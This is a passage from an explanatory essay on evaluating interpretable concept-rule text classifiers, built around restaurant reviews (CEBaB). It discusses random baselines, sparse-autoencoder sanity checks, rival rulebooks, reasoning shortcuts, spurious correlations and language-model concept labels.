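| Swapped names | They leave the model unchanged and exchange the names of its concepts, such as food and noise. | The score doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. |

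Training the Memory Reasoner on shuffled labels would be a useful control. Accuracy on new reviews should fall to chance, but the rules might still look sensible, because training rewards them for resembling the reviews they apply to. Both classes would contain the same mixture of reviews, so the model would probably learn similar descriptions of typical reviews for each. The printed review rulebook looks rather like that, with overlapping rules for "positive" and "negative". Researchers would have to shuffle the labels before fine-tuning BERT, or its representation of each text would still contain information about the real labels.

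Swapping names doesn't change any score that a program calculates from the model's numbers, so accuracy, agreement and deletion curves can't show that the names are right. Researchers need labelled texts or human judgment to check the names.

Random rules about restaurants can look sensible. Suppose a program randomly picks two of the four aspects and gives each one of six conditions: good, not bad, bad, not good, unknown or not unknown. If it also picks the class at random, 44 per cent of the rules contain no condition that counts against their class. If it picks the class that better suits the conditions, 78 per cent do. Raters who accept 80 per cent of the learned rules may therefore be doing little more than rejecting rules with an obvious contradiction.

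### Why random concepts can predict well

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yan and colleagues (2023), working with images, replaced concepts with random words and obtained similar accuracy. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen.

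Suppose a network represents each image by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and only $a$ matters for the class. Two random concepts might be $c_1=a+2b$ and $c_2=3a-b$. Neither means anything, but $(c_1+2c_2)/7$ equals $a$, so a classifier that receives only the two concepts can recover $a$. More generally, Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if a network's representations vary in only $m$ independent directions, a linear classifier can reproduce the network's predictions from $m$ random concepts.

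*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a related result without assuming such simple representations. The expected error of a linear classifier on random concepts falls steadily as their number grows, and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as internal values. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes a hierarchical design that limits this effect. With random concepts, the design still classified 75 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset where guessing would achieve 10 per cent.

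Twelve random concepts might be enough to predict a review's sentiment, even though they couldn't reproduce everything in BERT's representation of the review, which has hundreds of dimensions. Debot and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT to predict sentiment, so most random mixtures of those dimensions would contain some information about it. Rounding the concepts would prevent an exact reconstruction, but a rule selector that takes the text as direct input could still get the information from there.

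### Random baselines for language models

The most thorough comparisons with random baselines concern sparse autoencoders. These networks express a language model's internal representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Nobody knows the model's true features, so researchers often judge the learned ones by whether another language model can describe them.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on two versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. One of these kept the trained representations of single words. As a negative control, they used a version in which each word received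 a new random representation every time it occurred, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, using texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts belonged to the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for small models.

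The average score did not show how features from the random models differed from those in the trained models. Features from random models tended to respond to only one word or a few. One was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in a company's name and in Tony Stark, and Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some also had high scores.

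Heap and colleagues used only one family of models and one main collection of text, and they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They also mention earlier studies in which trained models did clearly better than random ones, including one on chess and one on single-layer models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores the direction that each feature contributes to the representation. In two baselines, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In another, they let the decoder's directions move by at most 37 degrees from their random starting points. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder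 with 73,728 features, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Reconstruction | Recognising a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Reconstruction is the share of variation in the representations that the features reproduce. Guessing would score 0.50 in the next column. The last column measures whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features from each version. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a decoder near random values.

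Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across several models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, in 21 of 30 for recognising concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equally good. The baselines also aren't entirely random, because much of each autoencoder is still trained. But the gaps are often small, and Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder confined to within 37 degrees of random directions has almost no chance of reaching any given true feature.

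Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of them, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43 per cent. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders in general.

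These findings apply only partly to concept rules. The 12 review concepts have names before training, and the encoder learns to match human labels for them, which random concepts wouldn't do. The warning is more relevant to concepts that a model finds by itself and people name afterwards, such as the clusters of atoms in the molecule experiment by Barbiero and colleagues.

The learned rules have no human labels, so a comparison with random rules is also relevant to them. Researchers could fix a random rulebook, train the rest of the Memory Reasoner and see how much accuracy it loses. It might lose very little. Suppose a rulebook has 15 rules, each with two conditions on different concepts, and a coin toss decides whether each concept must be present or absent. For any given review, each rule is true with probability 1/4, so the chance that all 15 are false is about 1.3 per cent, and the chance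 that all are true is negligible. The selector could then choose freely between yes and no for almost 99 per cent of reviews. With five conditions per rule, this falls to about 38 per cent, so the random rules need to be as long as the learned ones.

### Different rules, same predictions

A rulebook that beats all these controls may still be one of many that fit the data. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four accounts of the same crime contradict each other, as *Can we Agree?* (2023) explains. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the set of rivals for models with a concept encoder $g$ and a classifier $f$ as

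$$R(\varepsilon)=\{(f,g):\ L(f,g)\le L(f_{\text{ref}},g_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\}.$$

$L$ is the combined error on concepts and labels, measured on data not used for training, and $\varepsilon$ is how much worse a rival may be than a good reference model.

In this invented training set of 100 reviews, good food and good service always occur together.

| Number of reviews | Food good | Service good | Ambience good | Label |
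|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | yes | positive |
| 20 | yes | yes | no | positive |
| 10 | no | no | yes | negative |
| 30 | no | no | no | negative |

Rulebook A contains only "food good, therefore positive", and rulebook B contains only "service good, therefore positive". Both treat all other reviews as negative and label all 100 correctly. A rulebook that requires both good food and good service would also label them all correctly, as would one that requires either. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, and four of them never occur in the training set. Each missing combination could have either label, so 16 different ways of classifying reviews fit the training set perfectly.

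The lobster sentence with the rude waiter separates A from B, because A labels it positive and B does not. But if only 5 per cent of new reviews praise just one of the two aspects, the accuracy of A and B can differ by at most 5 percentage points. CEBaB is better than most collections of reviews for telling such rule sets apart, because its edits produced many mixed reviews.

Debot and colleagues varied the maximum number of rules for one of the two review classes and found similar accuracy whatever the limit. They regard this as robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is a good classifier. But it also means we can't use accuracy to choose between a small rulebook and a large one, even though the two may explain the same review differently. Without seeing the rulebooks, we can't tell whether the larger ones contained duplicates or rules that the selector never picked, or whether they divided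 the reviews into different groups.

### Comparing rulebooks from different runs

The easiest way to look for rival rule sets is to train the same model several times from different random starting points. This compares several trained models, whereas testing stability under small changes to the input examines only one. Debot and colleagues trained their model three times and got the same rules each time for both digit tasks. The rules for the reviews probably differed between runs, but they print only the first run's rulebook.

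A report on several runs should first state how many rules the runs share. Before counting, researchers need to remove redundant conditions and write equivalent rules in the same form, since "food bad" means the same as "food not good and food not unknown". If one run has five rules with real conditions, another has six, and three appear in both, the overlap is three out of eight different rules, or 38 per cent.

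Two rulebooks can share few rules and still classify reviews in the same way, so researchers should also apply the rules without the selector and measure how often the results agree, corrected for chance. If both rulebooks label 80 per cent of reviews positive, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance, so actual agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of 0.69. For models with a selector, it is also worth reporting how often two runs give the same explanation for the same review, because users see these explanations.

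Each of these figures should appear beside the equivalent figure for rulebooks trained on shuffled labels. Most CEBaB reviews don't mention noise, for example, so two runs might both learn "noise unknown" even if it had nothing to do with the rating.

The list of concepts can vary between runs too. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes an image classifier whose concepts came from GPT-3. A second request produced 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and accuracy went from an average of 71.95 per cent to 71.89 per cent. The explanations for individual images changed more, with different concepts and weights, although all the concepts seemed relevant.

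Agreement between runs shows that a result is repeatable, but different rules might predict equally well. Feng and colleagues argue that models trained from different random starting points usually rely on similar internal representations, so they train several image classifiers together and penalise them for giving the same image similar concept scores. A simpler way to look for rival rules would be to forbid the most important condition and train again. The Memory Reasoner allows this because a user can force a concept to be irrelevant in every rule. If rules without the food concept predict the ratings just as well, they are a rival to the original set. Researchers would have to measure this without the selector, which could otherwise make up for the missing condition.

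### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

So far, the rivals have used the same concepts in different rules. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study models in which the concepts themselves may also be wrong. Let $g$ be the true concepts of an input, $\alpha$ the function that turns them into the model's concepts, and $\beta$ the rules that turn those into a label. If $\beta^*$ is the true rule, perfect accuracy in training requires only that

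$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta^*(g)$$

for the combinations of concepts in the training data. A mistake in $\alpha$ can therefore cancel out a mistake in $\beta$.

In one task used by Bortolotti and colleagues, a model sees two handwritten digits and has to decide whether their sum is odd. It can do this by sorting digits into two groups, odd and even, without recognising any of them. Bortolotti and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut, or a joint reasoning shortcut if the model also learns the rules. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts when the correct rules are given and about 100,000 when the model has to learn them.

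Shortcuts can fail on new data. Suppose the training set never contains an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can then represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second digit's value from the first's. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for the missing kind of pair it gives −1, which is neither of the two labels.

Bortolotti and colleagues found this problem in trained models when they tested several on the odd-or-even task without concept labels. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect results, was at least 0.90 for the final labels but at most 0.49 for the concepts. The learned rules did no better than chance when applied to the true concepts. On digit addition, which has no shortcuts, most models learned both concepts and rules well.

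Concept labels help but don't fully solve the problem. When Bortolotti and colleagues supplied every label for the training set with missing pairs, one model scored 0.97 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.40 on the missing kind. If two concepts nearly always occur together, as food and service do in the invented reviews, the rules can use either one even if the encoder recognises both perfectly.

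Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if all the conditions below hold, the model must have the right concepts and rules, apart from the order and names of the concepts. The proof applies to models whose output depends on the input only through the concepts.

| Condition | Does it hold for restaurant reviews? |
|---|---|
| Each input determines its true concepts. | Doubtful, because raters disagreed about whether "average" food is bad. |
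| The true concepts determine the label. | No, because texts with the same aspects can have different star ratings. |
| No shortcut fits all the training data. | No, if there are no concept labels. With them, it depends on which combinations of aspects occur. |
| Uncertainty between concepts never makes the model more confident of a label. | This depends on the model. |
| Training achieves the best possible fit. | Nobody can normally confirm this for a neural network. |

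Without concept labels, reviews always allow a simple shortcut. The encoder reads the whole text, so one of its concepts can mean "positive review", and the only rule needed is "if this concept is present, the review is positive". Digit addition prevents this because the encoder processes each digit separately and can't encode the sum in a concept. The Memory Reasoner has concept labels for the reviews, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because its selector reads the text. Correct labels therefore can't establish that its rules are right, although they may be.

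### When rivals do no harm

Rival rule sets arguably don't matter as long as they agree on what the user needs. In the invented training set, all 16 ways of classifying reviews label a review negative if neither the food nor the service is good, so a user who only wants to be sure of that can pick any of them.

Rivals can be useful. Feng and colleagues describe them as a menu from which experts can choose a model that relies on concepts they trust. They also use disagreement between the models as a warning that a case is ambiguous and that the system should perhaps not answer. Two rivals can also both be right. In their example, one model may correctly identify a bird by its wing pattern and another by the shape of its beak.

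This is a good reply for someone who wants reliable labels, as long as food and service continue to go together. It doesn't help a researcher who claims to have discovered why reviews are positive, because A and B are different explanations. The researcher could report only what all the known rivals have in common, which here is that positive reviews praise both the food and the service. Even that conclusion depends on how thoroughly they have searched for other rivals.

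## Why text classification benchmarks invite overinterpretation

In restaurant reviews, the concepts are almost parts of the label, because a reviewer's opinion of the food is already much of their opinion of the restaurant. Anyone who eats out could write the rule "food bad, therefore negative" without seeing a model or a dataset. Most people would have accepted this rule before any model was trained, yet it looks like a discovery when a model learns it.

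How much a sensible rule proves depends on how often accidental rules look sensible too. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{sensible})}{P(\text{accidental}\mid\text{sensible})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{accidental})}\times\frac{P(\text{sensible}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{sensible}\mid\text{accidental})}.$$

Suppose that a rule is equally likely to be real or accidental, and that 90 per cent of real rules and 75 per cent of accidental ones look sensible. Finding that the rule looks sensible then raises the probability that it is real from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent. In a field where only 10 per cent of accidental rules look sensible, the same finding would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

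### Writing rules from the names alone

Researchers can measure the problem with a control. They give a person or a language model the names of the concepts and classes, but no texts, labels or learned rules, and ask for a rulebook the same size as the learned one, with about as many conditions per rule. They then apply both rulebooks to the same predicted concepts, without a rule selector, and mix the rules together for a blind rating. This shows how well a rulebook can do with common sense, which random rules can't show because they use no knowledge.

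One common-sense rule would call a restaurant review positive if it has more good aspects than bad ones. This gives the right answer for the lobster sentence, which has two good aspects and one bad one. If the rule classified 82 per cent of all reviews correctly, training would have added only about one percentage point, because the decision tree that Debot and colleagues trained on the predicted concepts reached 83.2 per cent.

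The learned rules could still be right in that case, since common sense is often right about restaurants. But neither their accuracy nor their ratings would show that the model had found anything in the data. The interesting rules would be those that nobody wrote from the names, such as any that require a review not to mention noise. Researchers could check whether these conditions improve accuracy on new reviews.

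Several people should write rules, because one person may write them badly. Using a language model is cheaper, but it may have been trained on the benchmark. CEBaB has been public since 2022, so a recent model's rules might not be based on the names alone.

Some results from Ludan and colleagues suggest that a language model can predict labels well mostly from prior knowledge. With at most ten labelled examples, GPT-4 predicted the star ratings of CEBaB reviews with a mean squared error of 0.272. Their Text Bottleneck Model, trained on 250 examples, had an error of 0.367. GPT-4 also sets the direction of each concept in that model. When it generates a concept, it assigns a number to each possible answer, typically +1 for a favourable one and −1 for an unfavourable one, and a regression then learns the concept's weight. Giving every concept the same weight would come close to the control proposed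 here, although GPT-4 is given labelled examples before it generates the concepts.

### Links that hold only in the dataset

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in a dataset but not in the task the dataset is meant to represent. Well-known examples come from natural language inference, where a program must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. To create the SNLI dataset, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise they read.

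*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) shows that the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that left patterns in the data. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the neutral one adds that she wants to help provide for her family. Such habits were common enough that a simple classifier could perform well using only the hypotheses. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers of this kind did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

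Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested classifiers on the hypotheses alone, from SNLI and from three datasets written by language models, and found artifacts in all of them. On SNLI, a model that only counts words reached 64 per cent accuracy and BERT reached 72 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three labels. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar artifacts.

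Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, go further and argue that in complex language tasks, every simple link between a single feature and a label is spurious. The meaning of a word depends on its context, so no word should make one label more likely than another by itself. To find words that do, one can compare the share $\hat p$ of texts containing the word that have a certain label with the expected share $p_0$:

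$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose two labels are equally common, and 52 per cent of the texts that contain "waiter" are positive. With 100 such texts, $z$ is 0.4, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, $z$ is 4, which would almost never happen by chance. Gardner and colleagues show that realistic datasets move further from the ideal as they grow, because the people who write the texts are biased.

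This standard seems too strict for concepts. It would make even "food bad" suspect as evidence for a negative review, yet the edited texts of Abraham and colleagues show that better food raises the rating. The standard works better for single words, but people may still disagree about which links are spurious. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) lists words that human annotators confirmed as spurious. For Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, the list includes "Canada" and "animals", which are easy to accept as spurious. For Amazon reviews it includes "average", although calling a product average suggests a lukewarm opinion of it.

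### Shortcuts at the level of concepts

A model can also learn to associate any mention of a subject with a label. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* with a review that calls a Thai steak "overdressed and underwhelming". If most training texts about food are positive, a model may label this review positive too, even if it has never seen the words "Thai steak".

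To measure such a shortcut, they compare texts that mention a concept with texts that don't. For each label $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the model's accuracy on texts with the concept minus its accuracy on texts without it. With two labels, the bias is

$$\text{Bias}=\Delta_{\text{positive}}-\Delta_{\text{negative}}.$$

In an invented example, a model correctly labels 95 per cent of positive film reviews that mention music and 91 per cent of those that don't. For negative reviews, the figures are 84 and 92 per cent. Accuracy is therefore 4 points higher for positive reviews that mention music and 8 points lower for negative ones, which gives a bias of 4 − (−8) = 12 percentage points. Overall accuracy hides most of this bias, because the average across the two labels is only 2 points lower for reviews that mention music.

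The invented figures resemble a real result. When Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews, they measured a bias of 12.07 points for music. Hiding the ten words most associated with music reduced the bias only to 8.28, so the model wasn't relying on just a few words. Adding texts in which ChatGPT had inserted a mention of music without changing the sentiment reduced the bias to 4.05.

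These figures may overstate the shortcut. A negative film review may mention the music because the soundtrack was the one good thing about the film, and such a review would be hard to classify even for a model with no shortcut. An experiment that changed only the training data is more convincing. The researchers removed the less favourable texts that mention a certain concept and retrained the model. For food in CEBaB, the bias rose from −0.71 to 14.94 points, and accuracy on texts about food fell from 74.12 to 58.14 per cent.

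On the original CEBaB data, the bias was less than one point for food, service and ambience. That is reassuring for rules learned from this benchmark, but the tests did not cover noise, the aspect behind the strangest conditions in the review rulebook.

The study tested DistilBERT, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are well behind current models, so the size of these effects may not carry over. GPT-3.5 learned from eight examples in its prompt instead of additional training. Its bias for the style of shoes was 11.58 points even when those examples had balanced labels, so the bias must have come from elsewhere, such as its earlier training or the reviews themselves.

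### Accepting a sensible rule, rejecting an odd one

Spurious correlations can lead readers of a rulebook to accept a sensible rule although the model relies on something else. Suppose a concept encoder has learned to mark "food good" whenever a review mentions a dish, and the rulebook contains "food good, therefore positive". The rule looks reasonable, and the model applies it exactly as written. But a review that calls a Thai steak underwhelming also counts as "food good", so the model classifies it as positive. Readers can't tell from the rule's wording that the concept detects mentions of food rather than praise for it.

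Readers may also reject an odd rule that accurately describes the model or the data. For a classifier trained on SNLI, the rule "the hypothesis contains 'not', therefore contradiction" could be true and useful, because it suggests that the classifier may ignore the premise. A reader might still delete it as absurd, since a sentence with "not" can easily follow from a premise.

Ludan and colleagues found a possible example of this. On SNLI, their model used concepts such as "Hypothesis Truthfulness" and "Premise Verification", which appear to concern only one of the two sentences. They connect these concepts with the known artifacts and suggest that interpretable models can help people discover biases in datasets. This may be right, but the concept scores may also depend on both sentences. GPT-4 receives both when it scores the concepts, so its scores may reflect whether the hypothesis is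 true according to the premise, which is almost the task itself. The model's accuracy of 86.4 per cent supports this explanation, because BERT reached only 72 per cent with hypotheses alone.

Researchers can test whether a rule describes the model accurately by changing the input, but not by reading the rule alone. For SNLI, they could keep the hypothesis and replace the premise. If the output rarely changes, the odd rule describes the model accurately. For reviews, they could rewrite the comments about the food to be negative. If the output stays positive, the sensible rule is misleading.

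### When "not good" doesn't mean "bad"

Concept labels can create similar misunderstandings. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) reduces the 12 CEBaB concepts to four (good food, good ambience, good service and good noise), each either present or absent. The instructions given to the language model Mixtral for labeling the reviews include an example with a rude waiter and no mention of food, in which both good service and good food get a zero. A complaint about an aspect therefore gets the same label as no mention of it, and the 81 possible combinations across the four aspects shrink to 16.

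The paper by De Santis and colleagues includes two restaurant reviews, both labelled positive. In the first, the food was great but came so quickly that the guests felt rushed. The second is identical except for an added complaint that the restaurant was too noisy. A version of the Deep Concept Reasoner classified the first review as positive, with the explanation "good food and not good service". It classified the second as negative, with the explanation "good food, not good service and not good noise". De Santis and colleagues consider the second explanation reasonable despite the wrong answer.

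The condition "not good noise" is also true of the shorter review, which doesn't mention noise. The explanation is convincing because readers take the condition to mean that the restaurant was loud. All four concepts have the same correct values for both reviews, so the rule for "negative" fits both equally well. Unless the model detected the concepts incorrectly, the different answers must come from the network that reads the text and composes the rule. The 12 concepts of Debot and colleagues avoid this problem by separating "bad" from "unknown", although a condition such as "service not good" still covers both.

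### Labels from a language model

Human labels are also imperfect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT label service in CEBaB reviews and found that it matched the accepted human label 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with an average agreement of 92.9 per cent among the five crowdworkers. By this measure, ChatGPT is almost as good as a person, but the percentage doesn't show whether its mistakes are random.

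A language model is trained on many reviews, so its labels may reflect the same expectations a reader has. It may mark the food as good in an enthusiastic review that doesn't mention food. Such mistakes would make the rule "food good, therefore positive" more accurate and no less convincing.

The dataset of Italian social media comments in the study by De Santis and colleagues gives some reason for concern. Its concepts are joy, trust, sadness and surprise, and its label is whether the comment is favourable. The table gives results for two models that used BERT to encode the comments.

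| Model | Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | learned from human labels | 74.67% | 76.33% |
| Rules | Mixtral | 70.74% | 80.47% |
| Weighted sum | learned from human labels | 75.01% | 77.00% |
| Weighted sum | Mixtral | 70.74% | 82.71% |

With Mixtral's concepts, the models agreed less with people about the emotions but predicted the label better. One explanation is that Mixtral's emotions partly restate whether the comment is favourable. The example in its instructions may encourage this. It shows a comment praising a cover version of a song as sweet and elegant, and gives joy, trust and surprise as the correct answer. The training also differed, which alone could explain some of the improvement. The models with human labels learned the concepts and the label together, while the others received the concepts from Mixtral and learned only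 the label.

Researchers could count labelling mistakes separately for each class. If a language model wrongly detects joy in 20 per cent of favourable comments and 2 per cent of unfavourable ones, it is probably reacting to the general tone.

Some evidence also supports such labels. De Santis and colleagues found that for restaurant and drug reviews, Mixtral's labels matched the human labels much more often than a baseline that gives all texts of a class the same concepts. Mixtral must therefore distinguish between concepts to a considerable extent, rather than only detecting whether a review is favourable.

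### Rules for contracts, peer reviews and hospital patients

Overinterpretation should be less likely in subjects where most readers don't know what to expect. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn plain-English rulebooks for three such tasks in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. The tasks are to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supports or contradicts a statement, whether a conference accepted a paper, based on its reviews, and whether a hospital patient will be readmitted, based on the discharge summary. The texts average 2,185 to 3,209 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the task, compared with 295 for a standard set of film reviews.

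The rulebook starts empty. One language model, GPT-4.1 mini, applies the current rules to a batch of training texts, and another, GPT-5.4 mini, examines the mistakes. If a rule applied when it shouldn't have, GPT-5.4 mini adds exceptions to it. If no rule applied and the default answer was wrong, it writes a new rule. The program keeps all the candidates and searches for the set $S$ of at most eight rules that maximises

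$$F(S)-\lambda\frac{|S|}{|D|},$$

where $F$ is the F1 score averaged over the classes, $|S|$ is the number of rules and $|D|$ is the number of texts used for the selection. With $\lambda=1$ and 400 texts, an additional rule has to raise the score by more than 0.0025. For tasks with two classes, the answer changes from the default as soon as any rule applies. There is no hidden selector, but GPT-4.1 mini still has to decide whether a phrase such as "disease is unstable" is true of a patient.

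A further stage trains a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on explanations that GPT-4.1 mini wrote using the rulebook. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then improves the smaller model. The final model no longer has access to the rules. The next table gives the average F1 scores.

| Method | Contracts | Peer reviews | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini without rules | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
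| GPT-4.1 mini with the rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-4B trained only on labels | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |
| Final model | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

The rulebook clearly helped with contracts and readmission, but its gain of 0.006 on peer reviews could easily be chance. Peer review is also the task where readers best know what to expect. One of its two rules matches phrases such as "cannot recommend acceptance", which are as close to the label as "overall restaurant quality" is in a restaurant review. Readmission is much harder to predict. About 22 per cent of the patients returned, so a program that always predicts no readmission would score 0.44.

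The comparison with GPT-4.1 mini without rules, like the control with names alone, shows what a language model can do with its existing knowledge. It doesn't show whether the rules had to come from the data. To test that, GPT-5.4 mini would have to write a readmission rulebook without any patient data. It might well produce rules about unstable cancer and complications after surgery, the subjects of the two rules that Zhou and colleagues print, because it already has knowledge about readmission that a reader without medical training may lack.

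Some details look more like traces of individual training cases than medical knowledge. The cancer rule has an exception for patients who had a transplant long ago and now have mild kidney problems that doctors manage conservatively. One of the rule's attached examples describes such a patient. The program adds an exception whenever a rule wrongly applies to a training case, and it learned the rulebook from only 180 cases, so this exception may come from a single patient, even though it looks like expertise to a layperson.

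Rule names can also mislead. One rule for rejecting papers is called "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique," which sounds like a reason to accept them. Zhou and colleagues point out that the name, which a language model wrote, describes the rule's exceptions.

They don't report asking lawyers, conference organisers or doctors to check the rules. They call the cancer rule "clinically meaningful", but this is their own judgment. Their formal evaluation is automatic and covers the explanations of individual answers, not the rules. A Gemini model rates from 1 to 5 how well an explanation uses the available evidence, and a fact-checking model estimates how far the evidence supports each sentence. For readmission, the evidence is a list of known risk factors, such as other illnesses and earlier hospital stays. An explanation can fit this list perfectly without giving the reason a particular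 patient was readmitted.

The two measures also disagree. When the smaller model learned to explain readmission without the rulebook, the Gemini rating rose from 3.65 to 4.29, while the fact-checking score fell from 0.178 to 0.057. Zhou and colleagues argue that the explanations had become shorter and used the evidence to reach a decision instead of repeating it. The LIAR dataset contains short political statements, in which almost any important phrase can look like a plausible explanation. On this dataset, the Gemini model gave its highest rating to the words highlighted for a classifier trained only on labels, although these highlights had the lowest fact-checking score.

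Zhou and colleagues also compare the final model's answers with the rulebook's. For readmission, the two agree on 87.1 per cent of patients. If both predicted readmission for 22 per cent of patients, they would agree on about 66 per cent by chance, and kappa would be 0.62. The rulebook therefore describes much of what the final model does, but less than the 87.1 per cent suggests.

Specialists could provide a better check by writing down their own rules before seeing the learned ones. They could then rate both sets, mixed with some rules whose class has been reversed, without knowing where each rule came from. If a learned rule that none of them had written predicted readmission at another hospital, it would be much stronger evidence of a discovery than a rule they all recognised.

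### Benchmarks built around users

In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) want benchmarks to test explanations as well as labels. As a first step, they suggest that the people who label a text also mark or write down their reasons, so that a program can measure how much a model's explanation overlaps with theirs. They acknowledge that this measure is crude. Two explanations can share most of their words and mean different things, and for written explanations, copying the input can score higher than methods designed for the task. A model can also score well by giving the same reasons as people, even if it didn't use those reasons to choose the label.

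In the longer term, they want to measure usefulness, which they define as what an explanation adds to the prediction alone when someone makes a decision. For example, a person may be entirely convinced by an explanation of why a claim is misleading and still share the claim. Testing every new method on people would be expensive, so they propose three substitutes.

One way to evaluate explanations is a game in which people search for texts that lead a model to give a bad explanation, and the benchmark keeps a text if most annotators vote that the explanation is poor. Another is to train a program to predict how people judge explanations. The third is to post explanations on social media and either count votes or measure whether the explanations slow the spread of a false claim.

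All three could reproduce the problem with restaurant rules. Annotators in the game might vote against an odd explanation that describes the model accurately, and a model could do well by giving the reasons they expect. A program trained on human judgments would learn the same preferences, and Schlegel and colleagues ask whether it might pick up its own spurious correlations. Votes on social media measure popularity. Measuring whether a false claim spreads less is better because it concerns what people do, but a persuasive explanation could reduce the spread without describing the classifier.

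A benchmark for concept rules could instead ask people to make a decision whose outcome is known. Suppose a restaurant has poor service and poor ambience, and its owner can afford to improve only one. Participants would read a review of the restaurant and the rules, then choose the improvement that would raise the rating more. If CEBaB contains an edited version of the review for each improvement, the crowdworkers' ratings of those versions show which choice is correct. Other participants would choose without the rules, to measure how well people do with common sense alone. Common sense should help little here, because the average effects of service and ambience are almost equal.
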